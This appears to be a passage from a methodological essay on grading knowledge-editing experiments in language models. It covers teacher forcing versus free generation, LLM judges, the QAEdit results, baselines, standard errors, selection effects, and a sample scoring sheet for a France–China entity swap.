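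Top-1 scoring is a reasonable default for short prompts that leave little choice about the next word, and the change in log-probability helps explain failures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the rank of the intended answer in its appendix whenever a swap fails to put it first, so a reader can tell a near miss from a swap that did nothing. Comparing the new and old answers is too weak a test to support a claim about what the model answers.

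### Answers with several tokens or several names

One token is often not enough to identify the answer, as all of this assumes. If a tokenizer makes "Port" a separate token, then Port Louis, Port Moresby and Port-au-Prince all share a first token, and a test of that token can't detect an edit that changes Haiti's capital from Port-au-Prince to Port Louis.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that "Kuala Lumpur" has four tokens, "Ku", "ala", "L" and "umpur", and that an edited model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.02. The model rarely produces the first token, but when it does, it almost always completes the name.

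A common way of testing edits, called teacher forcing, hides this failure. The tester feeds the model the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. Suppose the model above would have answered "Kingston". Its first token is wrong, but the tester supplies "Ku", and the model then correctly predicts "ala", "L" and "umpur". The usual score, the match ratio, is the share of tokens the model got right, so the model scores 75%.

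Park and Jo instead let the model write its own tokens and check whether the target appears in the text. They tested MEMIT with targets of one to four tokens, using 200 facts at each length. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, and the other two write from left to right. These are the percentages of successful edits:

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
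|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 | 33 | 47 |
| 4 | 89 | 95 | 27 | 34 |

Longer targets lower the left-to-right models' scores only slightly here. Most of LLaDA's failures on targets of two to four tokens had at least one token right. For the target "trance", LLaDA once produced "dance" and once "trit", each of which shares one of the target's two tokens. On four-token targets, an average of 50.7% of the target's tokens appeared somewhere in LLaDA's text, but the whole answer appeared only 26.5% of the time, so partial credit would have roughly doubled its score.

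Checking whether the output contains a string can accept wrong answers, because "Niger" is part of "Nigeria" and "Paris, not Beijing" contains "Beijing". Park and Jo reduce the second risk by letting the model write only as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers. The check also misses a correct answer under another name, such as "Peking" for Beijing or "renminbi" for the yuan, unless the researcher lists the alternatives in advance.

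A second language model can judge the answers instead. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the target and the model's answer, and had it reply "correct" or "incorrect". They told it to accept an answer that contains all the important information and contradicts none of it, regardless of word order and capital letters, and to reject an answer that the model repeats. They report that this judge agrees with human graders better than exact matching does.

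### QAEdit and freely written answers

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether edits that score well in published research would correct a model's mistakes in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from three public datasets that include real Google searches and trivia questions. Each question, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", comes with a reworded version. They tested six editing methods on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, applying each edit separately to the original model.

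They graded every edit in two ways. The usual way gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the answer to the length of the target and reports the match ratio. The realistic way puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it reaches a full stop, a line break or its end-of-text token, and gives the result to the judge. These are the averages over all methods and models, in percent:

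| Dataset | Edited question, usual grading | Edited question, realistic grading | Reworded question, usual grading | Reworded question, realistic grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The scores fall by similar amounts on the older datasets, so most of the drop comes from the grading rather than from harder questions. Under realistic grading, rewording a QAEdit question lowers the score by only about four more points.

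Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the grading separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in rows, each keeping the changes from the rows above. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new answer. WISE stores edits in a separate memory and sends some questions there. The ROME results use a corrected version of the method.

| Grading | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
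|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grading | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model build on its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace the match ratio with the judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The last step lowers scores the most, because the edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which counts as wrong only because of the judge's instruction about repetition. Another gave the target answer, Mary Kom, as the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, and then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

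This makes the headline drop harder to interpret. A model that repeats "Röntgen" has learned the fact but is unpleasant to use. The series also omits the unedited model, which may ramble too, especially without an instruction. Without an instruction, the score for ROME's model fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model decided when to stop. With one, it fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. A researcher who only wants to know whether an edit installed "Beijing" could reasonably grade the first sentence and count the rambling separately.

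The sizes of the steps are also rough. ROME scored 69.1% on Llama 3 8B in the main experiment but 55.6% in the last row above, with what appear to be the same settings. With 3,000 questions, that gap is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Researchers have since used QAEdit to test newer methods. Guo and colleagues used it on LLaDA and Dream, with 2,272 questions that the models had answered wrongly before the edit. Their method edits a model using several partly hidden versions of one statement. After its edits, at least 97.6% of the answers to the original prompts were correct on CounterFact and on BAKE, a benchmark that includes reversed questions. On QAEdit, where the edit is a statement and the test is a question that the model answers freely, 17.6% of LLaDA's answers and 23.8% of Dream's were exactly right, while 32.5% and 44.6% were at least partly right. The paper's introduction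 gives the higher figure for each model. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who compares the higher figures with another paper's exact-match score will overrate the method.

In the tests by Ye and colleagues, ROME's higher scores on multi-step questions also include partial credit, so they can't be compared with a share of correct answers either.

### What a template supplies

A template such as "The capital of X is" makes grading much easier, because the researcher can work out the right answer to every trial before running any of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* displays its swaps as a grid for each template. With three countries chosen for illustration, the targets for capitals would be:

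| Country in the prompt | France swapped in | China swapped in | Japan swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris (no edit) | Beijing | Tokyo |
| China | Paris | Beijing (no edit) | Tokyo |
| Japan | Paris | Beijing | Tokyo (no edit) |

Every pair of countries has a known target. The diagonal holds the unedited answers, which show whether the model knows each target. If it can't name Mongolia's capital when asked, no swap to Mongolia can succeed, and those failures are not evidence of whether the swap works.

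The template also supplies a baseline, the model's score without an edit. The baseline is zero for capitals, because no two countries in the grid share a capital, but above zero for continents. For example, a swap from China to Japan should leave the answer at "Asia", so a swap that has no effect still passes.

Guo and colleagues' results show why a baseline matters. On the reversed questions in BAKE, unedited LLaDA scores 22.4% and unedited Dream 20.3%. Editing only in the forward direction barely changes these scores, to 22.5% and 20.1%, but without the baseline about a fifth of the edits would seem to carry over to the reversed question. Park and Jo's specificity scores, read without a baseline, can make editing look more harmful than it is. After MEMIT edits, LLaDA gave the correct old answer about a similar subject in only 19% of cases, but the unedited model did so in only 18%, because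 the test requires the model to write the answer, which it often doesn't know.

Finally, a template supplies controls, such as the Germany prompt under the France edit. Passing a control means little unless the edit also changes the answers it should. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits in a row, GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the model's weights, had preserved every unrelated answer on QAEdit but, under realistic grading, gave the new answer to about 2% of the edited questions.

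A one-off fact supplies none of this, so the researcher has to choose one of three ways to grade it:

- Write a target by hand. "The country that gave the Statue of Liberty to the United States has its capital in" should end in "Beijing" after either kind of edit, although no other country fits the prompt. The researcher should write the target down before seeing any output, because almost any answer can look reasonable afterwards.
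- Record that there is no valid answer. "Before the euro, France used the" has no counterpart for China. The model will still write something, and the researcher can report it but shouldn't count it as a success or a failure.
- Test that the answer stays the same. "France gave the Statue of Liberty to the" should still end in "United States" after Beijing becomes France's capital. An edit that did nothing also passes, so this result is useful only next to a question whose answer did change.

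The question about the currency before the euro has a valid answer for some swaps. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment with a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer from the peseta to the franc.

### Why a pooled score misleads

The 192 swap trials on Sonnet 4.5 produced 76 successes, or 39.6%. For independent trials, the standard error of a success rate p over n trials is

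SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives √(0.396 × 0.604/192) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 33% to 47%.

The trials aren't independent, though. Each of the 16 templates has 12 pairs, which share its wording and presumably much of the computation that answers it. If all 12 pairs in a template always succeeded or failed together, the experiment would contain only 16 independent results. The standard error would then be √(0.396 × 0.604/16) = 0.122, or 12.2 points, and the range would be about 15% to 64%.

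Trials that share a template are only partly linked. If they always succeeded or failed together, the number of successes would be a multiple of 12, but it is 76. Templates in the same category are also linked, because they share the same four arguments. Swaps on countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps on number words in none of 48. If each category counted as one result, the standard error would be 24 points, and we could infer almost nothing about a fifth category from the experiment.

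Measuring the 39.6% rate more precisely wouldn't help much, because it depends on which categories the researchers included. With the same model and method, the rate would be 53% (76 of 144) if only the number words were left out, or 24% (34 of 144) if only the countries were.

The scores for each template and each entity are more informative than the total. Even for the countries, which scored 42 of 48, the six failures could have different causes. If they all came from one template, that template would score 6 out of 12 and the other three would be perfect, which would suggest that the model answers that question by another route. If they all came from prompts about one country, that country would score 6 out of 12, and the likely cause would be a weak vector for its name. Readers can check this in the appendix grids, and any paper with a few hundred trials could print similar ones.

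Each one-off question should have its own line with the prompt, the expected answer, and the answers before and after the edit. Averaging these questions into the template score is a mistake, particularly when the answer should stay the same. For example, if a weak edit succeeds in 10 of 48 template trials (21%), adding ten one-off questions whose answers correctly stay the same raises the score to 20 of 58 (34%).

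### Which facts and edits enter the score

Researchers usually drop some items before computing a score, often for good reasons, but this changes what the score means.

Tests of unwanted changes can only use facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. An edit to France can't remove the answer "Berlin" for Germany if the model never gave it. But facts that a model answers confidently may behave differently from the rest. For causal tracing, Park and Jo kept only the facts that each model answered correctly, which left a different set for each of four models. They then divided the facts into thirds by how confident the clean model was. In LLaDA, restoring the best state recovered 17.7% of the lost probability in the least confident third and 31.0% in the most confident, so a stricter filter would have produced a stronger result. When Park and Jo compared models only on facts about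 which they were equally confident, the difference between the diffusion models and the others remained.

QAEdit does the opposite and keeps only the questions that the unedited model got wrong, which left 12,715 for Llama 2, 10,213 for Mistral and 10,467 for Llama 3. Every model therefore starts at zero, which makes the scores easy to read, but each is tested on a different set of questions. QAEdit also measures how well an editor fills gaps and corrects errors, usually about fairly obscure subjects. It would never include France's capital, because all of these models already get that right. Replacing a fact that the model has seen thousands of times may be harder, but QAEdit doesn't test that.

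Choosing items with extreme scores creates another problem. The experiment on naming and avoiding a country used 63 items on which Sonnet 4.5 had given the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. Some items will have met these limits partly by luck, so any disturbance to the model would tend to make their scores worse through regression to the mean. The control with another concept's vector had a much smaller effect, so luck doesn't explain the main result.

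Selection after the edit can even reverse a comparison between methods. Many papers test the consequences of an edit only when the edit itself has taken effect, as Cohen and colleagues did in RippleEdits. Here are two invented editors with 100 edits each:

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that take effect | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, edits with the right answer to a follow-up question | 45 | 63 |
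| Score among edits that took effect | 75% | 70% |
| Score among all edits | 45% | 63% |

Editor A looks better on the conditional score because it fails on the difficult facts, which that score excludes. The conditional score measures only whether consequences follow once a fact is in place, so it should appear alongside the other score.

Filters also leave small samples. CounterFact has so few long answers that only seven of Park and Jo's 500 edits had three-token targets for LLaDA. Four of the seven succeeded (57%). With 200 three-token targets from another dataset, the rate was 33%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but a rate based on seven edits has a standard error of 19 points, so the 57% was too imprecise to be very informative. Papers should report the number of items left after filtering next to every percentage.

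### A scoring sheet for the France edit

The sheet below lists the target answers for both kinds of edit. The entity swap exchanges France and China in both directions. An editor who decides that the city of Beijing moved to France should change the river target before running the test.

| Prompt | Unedited | After the entity swap | After the attribute edit | Also accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | Beijing | Beijing | Peking |
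| France's capital city is | Paris | Beijing | Beijing | Peking |
| The country that gave the Statue of Liberty to the United States has its capital in | Paris | Beijing | Beijing | Peking |
| The river through the capital of France is the | Seine | Yongding | Yongding | – |
| Most people in France speak | French | Chinese | French | Mandarin for Chinese |
| The currency of France is the | euro | yuan | euro | renminbi or RMB for yuan |
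| France is on the continent of | Europe | Asia | Europe | – |
| Beijing is the capital of | China | France | France or China | – |
| The capital of Germany is | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | – |
| Before the euro, France used the | franc | No valid answer | franc | – |
| France gave the Statue of Liberty to the | United States | United States | United States | America, US |

For each prompt, the researcher should record four things:

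1. The most likely next token and its probability, before and after the edit.
2. The change in log-probability of the target and of the old answer, counting all the tokens of each.
3. The text that the model writes with greedy decoding until it stops, without any help from the correct answer.
4. The grade for the first sentence of that text, and separately whether the model went on to repeat or contradict itself.

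The whole sheet needs three runs, one with the unedited model, one with the edit applied to every prompt, and one with a control edit of the same kind between two other countries, such as Japan and Brazil. The answers from the control run should match the "Unedited" column. Other countries can then replace France and China in the template rows, with one score for each template and one for each country. The last two rows stay as single items.

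An unedited model already passes seven of the eleven rows in the attribute column, or 64%, so the first four rows, where the answer has to change, need to be scored separately from the rows where it has to stay the same.
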